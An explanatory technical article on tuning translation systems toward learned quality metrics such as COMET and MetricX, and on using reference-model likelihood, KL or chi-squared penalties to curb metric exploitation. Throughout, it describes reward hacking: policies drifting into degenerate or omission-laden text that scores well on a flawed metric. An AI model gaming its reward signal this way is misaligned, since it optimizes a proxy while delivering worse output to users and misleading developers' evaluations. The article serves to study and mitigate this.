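# Keeping model likelihood or a KL penalty when optimizing toward learned text metrics

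## Learned metrics, model likelihood and why both are kept

A learned metric is a neural model trained on human quality scores to score similar texts. The best-known ones, including COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, score machine translations. Developers first used them to compare finished systems. Now they also use them as optimization targets, either by picking the translation with the highest score or by training the translation model to raise its scores. This improves the translations up to a point, after which the scores keep rising but the translations stop improving or get worse. This is metric exploitation. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it reward hacking, which *RIVAL* (2025) defines as exploiting flaws in the reward signal and so optimizing a proxy instead of the true goal.

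A common safeguard is to include in the objective, alongside the learned metric, the probability that the original, untuned translation model gives to the text. This original model is called the reference model. It is unrelated to a reference translation, which is a human translation used as a standard of comparison. Both quantities are useful because of where each comes from and how each fails.

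### How a model assigns probability to a translation

A translation model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the source sentence $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole output $y$. Such products get tiny very quickly, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

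$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p(y_k\mid y_{<k},x)$$

This sum is the log-probability, or log-likelihood, of the output. For example, an output might have three tokens, the last of them an end-of-sentence marker, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.1, and its natural logarithm is about −2.30. Each additional token can only lower the total, so long outputs have low log-probabilities whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens $L$ gives an average per token (here −0.77) and removes much of this effect.

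There are too many possible outputs to check them all for the most probable one. Beam search approximates this by extending a few of the best partial translations at each step. Sampling instead draws outputs at random according to the model's probabilities. Either method can produce a candidate list, which is a set of translations of the same source sentence.

### Human ratings and the metrics fitted to them

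The ratings behind learned metrics come mostly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, and follow a few protocols. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark every error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the 2025 evaluation generally deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark the errors without categorizing them, then score the translation on a slider from 0 to 100.

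Older metrics need no ratings. BLEU measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and penalizes translations that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead.

COMET works differently, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes. Its developers start with a pretrained multilingual language model and add a component that outputs a single number. They then train it to predict the human score from the source, the translation and a reference translation. Leaving out the reference gives a quality estimation (QE) metric, such as CometKiwi. QE metrics are the convenient choice for tuning because they can score translations of sentences that no human has translated. MetricX-25 follows the same general approach with a larger base model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and with both DA and MQM scores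 from 2015 to 2023.

These metrics track human judgment less well than their reputation suggests, at least on recent test sets. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the official results of the 2026 WMT evaluation, which average one measure of agreement with people on single segments and one on whole systems. General-purpose language models prompted to act as judges scored about 0.83, the old lexical metric chrF 0.746, the 2022 version of COMET 0.736, and the 2022 CometKiwi 0.575. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from earlier years, because the 2026 ratings used a new variant of ESA for the first time (Garland and Berger, 2026, *Pterodactyl*).

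### From measurement to objective

The simplest use of a metric as a target is reranking: generate a candidate list, score every candidate, output the winner. With one metric and $N$ samples this is best-of-N. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a variant for metrics that require a reference translation. It treats the other candidates as stand-ins for the missing reference and picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to them:

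$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}u\big(y^{(j)},y\big)$$

Here $u$ is the metric and the $y^{(j)}$ are samples from the model. Probable translations appear more often among the samples, so the model's likelihood partly influences the result without an explicit term for it. Reranking leaves the model unchanged, but every translation requires extra computation. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, mention a leading system from 2024 that drew 100 samples per prompt from a 70-billion-parameter model.

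Reinforcement learning moves that computation into training. The model being trained is called the policy when treated as a probability distribution over outputs. It produces translations, the metric gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward translations more probable. Early work used BLEU as the reward, while later systems use learned metrics. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines xCOMET, a COMET descendant that also locates errors, with scores from a language-model judge, an overlap measure for key terms and a penalty for repetition.

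Preference training achieves a similar result using pairs of translations. The developer takes two translations of one source, labels the one with the higher metric score as preferred, and trains the model to raise that translation's probability relative to the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method. The metric is applied before training starts, but the labels still contain its errors.

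### The most probable translation can be a bad one

Learned metrics are needed even though the model already assigns a probability to every output, because the most probable output is often useless. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search procedure and ran it on an English–German test set with a standard model of the time. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty string, and beam search gave decent translations only because it failed to find that output.

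Part of the explanation is that an empty output has only one token, the end marker, while a real translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) also identifies label smoothing as a cause. This training technique keeps the model from becoming fully confident and lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points. If each token's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.85, a 30-token translation has less than a fifth of its original probability.

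*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) argues that when a model's most probable output is bad, this discredits searching for that output but reveals little about the distribution as a whole. Sampling from the model rarely produces the empty string, even where it is the single most probable output, because the probability of good translations is spread over many similar wordings. Likelihood can therefore be informative among ordinary candidates but misleading for the most probable ones.

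Model likelihood is a weak signal of translation quality even among ordinary candidates. Wu and colleagues took recent translation models built on large language models and trained them on about 2,000 source sentences to bring log-probability into line with a QE metric. Translations improved on other metrics and in human evaluation, and the retrained model's average log-probability tracked human ratings better than some dedicated QE metrics did. These gains suggest that the original probabilities did not rank translations well.

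### Optimizing a metric outside its training data

A metric's score is roughly the true quality plus some error. When a developer scores one translation per system and averages over a test set, much of the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel when the developer picks the highest-scoring of 200 candidates, because a candidate can win either by being good or by having a large error in its favor, and adding candidates makes such an error more likely. Training toward the metric can favor these errors even more, because it can shift the policy toward kinds of text that the original model would almost never have produced.

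The errors are likely to be largest for such text. Metrics learn from human ratings of output from working translation systems, which includes few or no serious failures. Zouhar and colleagues scored a file of blank lines with the 2022 COMET and got an average of 0.335 for English–German, where a rater following the DA guidelines would give zero. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on Japanese–Chinese translations from half-trained models, some of them close to gibberish. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 both had trouble ranking the worst systems correctly. Knowles and colleagues warn that this could affect translation models trained on such metrics, particularly early in training.

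*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provides direct evidence that people dislike translations chosen by a learned metric alone. It compared ordinary beam search with reranking lists of up to 200 candidates using only COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET. Human annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Test set | COMET, beam search | COMET, reranked | Human rating, beam search | Human rating, reranked |
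|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English–Russian, news | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English–German, talks | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| English–French, talks | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

COMET rose every time without any rise in the human rating. The drop in human rating for German talks is too small to be meaningful, but the drop for Russian is large, and a separate MQM annotation of the Russian output found 80 critical errors, against 49 for beam search. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related, so a rise in one after optimizing the other is weak evidence of better translation. BLEU fell on all four test sets.

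Reports from reinforcement learning support this. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly as a COMET-type reward rose. A fall in BLEU is weak evidence by itself because good paraphrases also lower it, but the paper attributes this one to vague paraphrases and to source words copied into the output. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failure cases of MetricX that lead to reward hacking during training. The language-model judges that led the 2026 results presumably leave less error to exploit, but their agreement with human raters is still well short of perfect.

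### What the reference model adds

Developers typically train translation models on large collections of human translations, so the reference model's probability reflects how plausible a text is as a translation of the given sentence. The metric learned from a comparatively small set of ratings. Where the two make different mistakes, it is harder for an output to score well on both than on either alone.

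There is good evidence that learned metrics and model likelihood make different mistakes, at least for older metrics. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators annotate 3,415 German–English machine translations, of which 294 were hallucinations (text detached from the source). COMET-QE found fewer than half as many of these as simple measures of the model's own uncertainty did. The best detector that needed no reference translation was the average log-probability per token, which did about as well as the version of COMET that compares against a human translation. The model already computes this value while translating.

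Metrics have since improved on this point. *xCOMET* (2023) reports that it mostly scores hallucinations lower than other errors, so there is less need for likelihood to catch them. Likelihood can also miss bad output. Knowles and colleagues also tested a metric that is just the average log-probability under a Gemma model, after calibration training of the kind Wu and colleagues devised. It scored the worst system, whose output was almost entirely unreadable, about as high as strong WMT entries. This may be because the half-trained systems repeated themselves, and repetition is easy to predict one token at a time. The calibration had changed the model's original probabilities, so the result doesn't directly apply to an unmodified reference model, but it is a reason not to rely on likelihood to filter out nonsense.

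### KL divergence

In reranking, adding the reference model is straightforward: each candidate's total is its metric score plus $\beta$ times its log-probability, where the weight $\beta$ sets how much the second part counts. Reinforcement learning usually applies the safeguard to the policy as a whole, as a penalty on its distance from the reference model. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, take the outputs that the policy produces, work out how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

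$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a sentence has only two possible translations, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. If training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.29+0.80=0.51$$

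and if it moves all the way to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. The cost comes from B, the translation that the reference model considers unlikely. Had the reference model given B only 0.001, the even split would have cost 2.76, more than five times as much. The penalty is therefore mild on a policy that redistributes probability among plausible translations and steep on one that drifts into text the reference model all but rules out. (The order of the two distributions matters. With the roles swapped, the even split in the first example gives 0.37.)

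Training then maximizes the average metric score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, an objective closely related mathematically to the reranking sum. In both, a larger $\beta$ keeps outputs closer to the reference model, and the developer has to choose its value. That raises the questions of how much quality a given $\beta$ protects, how much metric score it gives up, and how to set it when the obvious yardstick is the metric being optimized.

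Learned metrics become less reliable when systems are optimized toward them. When Lavie and colleagues compared metrics with human rankings of the 2025 systems, the 2022 COMET had an agreement of 0.709. When they kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, its agreement rose to 0.770, while that of chrF, which hardly anyone optimizes any more, stayed at about 0.79. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organized the translation task, also cautioned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favor systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding, and they left the official ranking to human raters.

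## What the weight controls, with a worked example

The weight β sets how much higher a candidate's metric score must be to offset a lower log-probability. With β = 0.01, a candidate whose log-probability is one unit lower than another's (about 2.7 times less probable) needs a metric score 0.01 higher to tie. The same trade-off applies in reranking and in KL-penalized training, because both objectives lead to the same probability distribution.

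### The distribution that both objectives share

Take a single source sentence, and let $R(y)$ be the metric score of output $y$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find it, multiply the reference model's probability of every output by $\exp(R/\beta)$, then rescale the products so that they sum to one:

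$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of all the products. Solving this equation for the score gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe KL-penalized reinforcement learning, DPO and several related methods as attempts to solve this problem. Real training runs only approximate the solution.

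Multiplying the logarithm of $\pi^{*}(y)$ by β gives $R(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\beta\log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every output of a given source sentence, reranking by $R+\beta\log p$ selects the candidate that is most probable under $\pi^{*}$.

### An invented example

Suppose a system has four candidate translations of one sentence, with invented numbers for each. A is a faithful translation, B is a good but freer paraphrase, C reads well but leaves out a number, and D is degenerate text that exploits a flaw in the QE metric. The last four columns show the total $R+\beta\log p$ at four values of the weight $\beta$.

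| Candidate | log p | QE score | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful | −8 | 0.82 | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| B, paraphrase | −11 | 0.86 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.805 | 0.849 |
| C, number missing | −14 | 0.88 | 0.600 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.866 |
| D, degenerate | −40 | 0.93 | 0.130 | 0.530 | 0.730 | 0.890 |

Each column has a different winner. Two candidates tie when β equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their log-probabilities. A and B tie at 0.04 / 3 (about 0.0133), and A wins at any larger β. B wins between that value and 0.02 / 3 (about 0.0067), C wins between 0.02 / 3 and 0.05 / 26 (about 0.0019), and D wins below that.

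The weight excludes D much more easily than C. D is so improbable that even a small β rules it out. C is a fluent sentence with one serious error, and the reference model assigns it a probability only moderately lower than that of the good translations. A developer who picked β = 0.005 because it removed all the gibberish would still get C, with its missing number.

### One choice against a distribution

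Reranking and training can behave differently even with the same β and $\pi^{*}$. At β = 0.01, the reranker always returns B. If the four candidates were the only possible outputs, sampling from a policy that had reached $\pi^{*}$ would return B 58% of the time and A and C 21% of the time each. The reference model produces C only 0.2% of the time. Doubling β to 0.02 reduces the trained policy's rate for C to 3.5%. Beam search would bring the trained policy's behavior closer to the reranker's by favoring the most probable outputs.

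The difference is also large when β is very high. A KL-trained policy then reverts to the reference model, which is safe if that model was acceptable. A reranker picks the most probable candidate, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model's most probable output can be the empty string. Suppose the list also contained an empty string with a log-probability of −6 and a score of 0.34, close to the average that COMET gave to blank lines. It would beat A at any β above 0.24, although the reference model would produce it only about once in 400 samples.

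A reranker can also sample instead of taking the top candidate. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes soft best-of-N, which draws $N$ outputs from the reference model and returns one with probability proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) With enough samples, the distribution of returned outputs approaches $\pi^{*}$. Adding a log-probability term would count the likelihood twice, because likely outputs already appear more often among the samples. The paper's theory and experiments suggest that this smoothing reduces metric exploitation, especially when the metric is poor.

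A reranker can only choose from its list, whereas $\pi^{*}$ covers every possible output. D has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$, so the chance that it appears among 200 samples is less than one in a quadrillion. Training can still reach D in stages, since each update raises the probability of similar text and the next samples come from the updated policy. A policy's behavior also depends on how many bad outputs there are. At β = 0.01, B is about 3.6 billion times as probable as D under $\pi^{*}$, but a few billion variants of D would together be as probable as B. A reranker compares candidates one at a time, so the number of variants wouldn't affect its choice.

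### Why β has no meaning without the metric's range

Dividing $\pi^{*}$ for one output by $\pi^{*}$ for another removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model sets the starting odds between two outputs, and the metric multiplies those odds by exp(score difference/β). With a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and β = 0.01, that factor can be as large as exp(100), or about $10^{43}$. With a metric that has a 25-point range, the same β allows exp(2500), a number with more than a thousand digits. β would have to be 0.25 to give the second metric the same maximum influence as the first. A β copied from a paper that used a metric with a different range will therefore have a different effect unless it is rescaled.

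The full range is only a rough guide, because the candidates for one sentence usually cover a small part of it. In the example, the scores differ by at most 0.11, so at β = 0.01 the largest factor is exp(11), about 60,000. The typical spread of scores among the reference model's own outputs is a better unit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it, plotting results against the weight divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy. Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards during training, which changes the effective β even though the β setting stays the same.

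### How far best-of-N moves

Best-of-N has no β, so its distance from the reference model depends on $N$. For samples drawn independently from the reference model, many papers have reported this distance as

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=200$ this is about 4.3 nats, the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples the system draws, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is its value when the system always returns the better output, but the formula keeps growing with $N$.

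The bound is close to the true value when the samples contain few duplicates. This is realistic for long, open-ended answers, but less so for translation, particularly of short sentences, where a model may produce the same wording many times in 200 samples. Published KL figures for best-of-N in translation may therefore be too high.

Best-of-N can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most $N$, because an output can only win if it is among the samples. For the KL-penalized optimum $\pi^{*}$, with a 0-to-1 metric and β = 0.01, the limit is exp(100).

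Even so, a factor of 200 is enough to reduce quality, as the lower human ratings after COMET-QE reranking showed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why larger lists can give worse results. Their upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy is a sum of two terms. The first shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger list is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows as $\sqrt{N}$ times the metric's typical error on the reference model's outputs. They also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow this way. They call $N$ a weak regularizer at best, because it controls both the search for good outputs and the exposure to metric errors.

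### Bad outputs that the reference model finds likely

The safeguard depends on bad outputs being improbable under the reference model. When they aren't, it fails at every β. Suppose the example has a fifth candidate, E, a fluent translation that gives an ambiguous word its more common sense, which is wrong in this sentence. E has a log-probability of −7 and a QE score of 0.87. Both are higher than the values for A and B, so neither can beat E at any positive β. E wins at every β above 0.0018, and D wins below that.

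*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, makes the same point with the odds formula. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the odds between them depend only on the metric and β. Raising β brings those odds closer to even but never changes which output is favored. Raising β doesn't help with E either, because E starts with better odds than A. Errors of this kind are plausible in translation because the reference model and the metric may have learned from similar text and share its biases. A second metric or a targeted check is a better remedy for these errors than a larger weight.

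He and colleagues also point out the opposite problem. Of two outputs with equal scores, $\pi^{*}$ favors the one that the reference model already preferred, however good the other is. Suppose an excellent free translation has a log-probability of −20 and a score of 0.90. If it were added to the original four candidates, it would win only for β between 0.0015 and 0.0033. At those weights, other sentences would get translations like C, so no single β for all sentences can both select this translation and exclude ones like C.

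### Heavy-tailed metric errors

A KL penalty can also fail to stop a model from exploiting improbable outputs if the metric's errors are extreme enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

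The strategy is to produce outputs with extremely high scores, but very rarely. Suppose a reference output scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and a policy behaves like the reference model except that it gives outputs scoring above $t$ a total probability of $1/t$. For comparison, the table includes a light-tailed case in which a reference output scores above $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

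| Threshold t | Score gain, heavy tail | KL, heavy tail | Score gain, light tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the gain stays the same as $t$ grows, while the KL penalty nearly vanishes. At $t$ = 10,000, the policy behaves like the reference model on all but one output in ten thousand, so its translations are no better on average, but its score is 1.5 points higher. A policy could get any larger gain the same way. With the light tail, extreme scores are so much rarer that the penalty doesn't fall.

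This result has limited direct application to translation metrics. A score with a fixed range can't strictly be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded or light-tailed rewards prevent the problem. They tested two reward models for chat assistants, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, for a reward gain of less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, so more exploitable ones may exist.

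Light tails don't make the penalty sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero, assuming that quality and metric error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that quality has no upper bound. They think real reward models violate the independence assumption. One of their examples is a metric that is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on middling outputs. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling outputs whose scores were raised by error. This is a more realistic concern for translation metrics than an unbounded score, because their errors probably vary with the kind of text.

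### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Several researchers argue for replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^{2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1$$

In the earlier example with two possible translations, making B a hundred times less likely under the reference model raises the KL divergence of an even split from 0.51 to 2.76 and the chi-squared divergence from 1.8 to 249. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence grows from about 100 to about 10,000 as the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. Exploiting rare outputs with enormous scores, which defeats the KL penalty, therefore incurs a larger chi-squared penalty as those outputs become more extreme.

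There is a more general reason to prefer it. Let ε be the metric's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, which a developer can estimate by having people rate a sample of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the metric's average error on the outputs of any other policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\text{error}|\,\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^{2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

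If ε is 0.05 and the chi-squared divergence is 8, the average error is at most 0.15. The divergence therefore measures how far the metric's known accuracy carries over to the new policy. The same inequality gives the $\sqrt{N}$ in the best-of-N analysis. Best-of-N raises no output's probability by more than a factor of $N$, so the term under the root is at most $N$.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty also has a simple form. If the penalty is β times half the divergence, then

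$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{R(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

with the threshold τ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, and outputs that score below τ get no probability at all. With a 0-to-1 metric and β = 0.01, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 101.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this difference to argue that the KL penalty is too weak. In their example, the reference model produces a decent output half the time, a useless one nearly all the rest, and two others very rarely. One of the rare outputs is excellent and the other is useless, but their reward model scores are swapped. If each rare output has a probability of 0.5%, a KL-penalized policy at the best β produces the decent output 83% of the time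 and the overrated rare one 8% of the time. With a pure chi-squared penalty at its best β, the figures are 98% and 2%. The paper also gives a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails at every β. These are worst cases designed to separate the two penalties, so they don't show how often the difference matters in practice.

Chi-squared also works at decoding time. Huang and colleagues, in their best-of-N paper, estimate τ from a list of samples and then draw an output according to the formula above. In their tests on grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew. The chi-squared version kept its accuracy, but its β still needed tuning.

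### Experiments and replies

Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, and derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward therefore needs a smaller penalty.

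One experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

| Weight | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
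| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

At their best weights, the two penalties perform similarly (16.94 against 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs). Chi-squared's clearer advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of weight. It beat the starting model at five weights across a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. It was also more consistent from run to run. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers with those of the starting model, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a similar median of 51.5%, but one of them exploited the proxy and won only 12%.

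Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. They also consider the guarantee weak against the worst reward function that would fit the same correlation, so they optimize for that worst case directly. Their method keeps a chi-squared penalty but subtracts the square of the policy's average proxy reward from the divergence, and it changes the weight to $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ for a proxy with a standard deviation of one. This makes little difference for an accurate metric, raising the weight from 0.44 to 0.48 at $r$ = 0.9, but at $r$ = 0.4 it raises the weight from 0.92 to 2.29.

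In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method did better on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had undertrained the auxiliary network that estimates the divergence in simulated control tasks. That criticism applies less to translation, where both models' probabilities for an output can be computed directly. The new method still depends on $r$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose it.

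*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a suitable weight may not exist. The experiment used four small simulated grid environments, with three policies in each: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the proxy reward, and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten training runs, the researchers checked whether any positive weight on a KL or square-root chi-squared penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With one way of selecting actions, both penalties had a suitable weight in every run of one environment and in no run of the other three. With another, the square root of chi-squared had a suitable weight in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four environments, and KL in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Grid environments are very different from translation, but the failure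 resembles that of candidate E. Chi-squared changes how heavily moving away from the reference model is penalized, which can't help when the bad behavior scores higher and is closer to the reference model than the good behavior.

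## Reranking translations by a tuned mix of likelihood and quality scores

A reranker can combine the reference model's log-probability with several learned metrics at once. The developer gives every candidate a weighted sum of scores and outputs the one with the highest total:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\Big[w_0\log p(y\mid x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,q_k(x,y)\Big]$$

Each $q_k$ is a QE metric, and the $w$'s are weights. With a single metric, this is the same as $R+\beta\log p$, where $\beta=w_0/w_1$. With several metrics there are several weights to set, and developers usually fit them on a development set, a collection of source sentences with human translations held out of training.

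### The noisy-channel precursor

Translation researchers used this kind of sum before QE metrics were good enough to include in it. Noisy-channel reranking adds two more models to the ordinary translation model. One translates backward and gives the probability of the source given the translation, $p(x\mid y)$. The other is a language model that gives the probability of the translation as a piece of text, $p(y)$. Bayes' rule connects the three:

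$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(x)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so with perfect models the two sides would rank candidates identically. The extra models help only because real models make different mistakes. A backward model, for example, should be good at catching omissions, because if a translation leaves out a number, as candidate C did earlier, the model has little basis for predicting that number in the source.

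*Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes an early neural version, which takes a weighted sum of the three log-probabilities and a term for output length, with the weights fitted to BLEU. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Yee, Ng and colleagues reported gains of up to 3.2 BLEU over the ordinary model on German–English. The method was soon common at WMT. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) reports using it to choose every translation submitted. *Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021) describes a search over 1,000 random weight settings, with each weight between 0 and 2. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021) reports reranking only 15 candidates per sentence and giving both extra models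 the same weight, for which values between 0.5 and 0.7 worked well.

In all these systems, developers fixed the weight of the translation model's log-probability at one and tuned the weights of the scores added to it. Rerankers built on learned metrics use QE scores instead of the backward model and the language model.

### Preparing the scores

Reranking can't produce anything better than the best candidate on the list, so the results depend on how the developer generates candidates. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared several generation methods, using lists of up to 200 candidates. Reranking candidates from unrestricted sampling usually gave worse results than ordinary beam search. Reranking candidates from beam search or nucleus sampling worked much better. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds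 a threshold, here 0.6. Both methods already favor probable text, so the reference model influences the result even if its log-probability has no weight in the sum.

The likelihood term can be the summed log-probability, which favors short outputs, or the average per token. If a 20-token translation averages −0.4 per token, its total is −8. A version that leaves out five tokens but has the same average totals −6, so at β = 0.01 the likelihood term favors it by 0.02. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) describes the per-token average as the standard fix.

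The average also has drawbacks. Appending a repeated phrase of ten tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.05, would raise the average of the 20-token translation from −0.40 to −0.28, although the sum would fall slightly. Averaging also changes the meaning of β. A weight of 0.2 on the average is equivalent to a weight on the sum of 0.01 for a 20-token output and 0.005 for a 40-token output. Finally, the link to the KL-penalized optimum $\pi^{*}$ no longer holds, because its formula uses the summed log-probability.

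A third option is to keep the sum and add output length as a separate feature with its own weight, as the 2016 system did. A reward of 0.4β per token would cancel the advantage of the shorter version above. The fitted length weight may also offset some of the QE metrics' length bias.

The QE metrics then score every candidate. With 200 candidates and four metrics, this takes 800 evaluations per sentence, and the total grows in proportion to the number of candidates. MBR decoding compares every candidate with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

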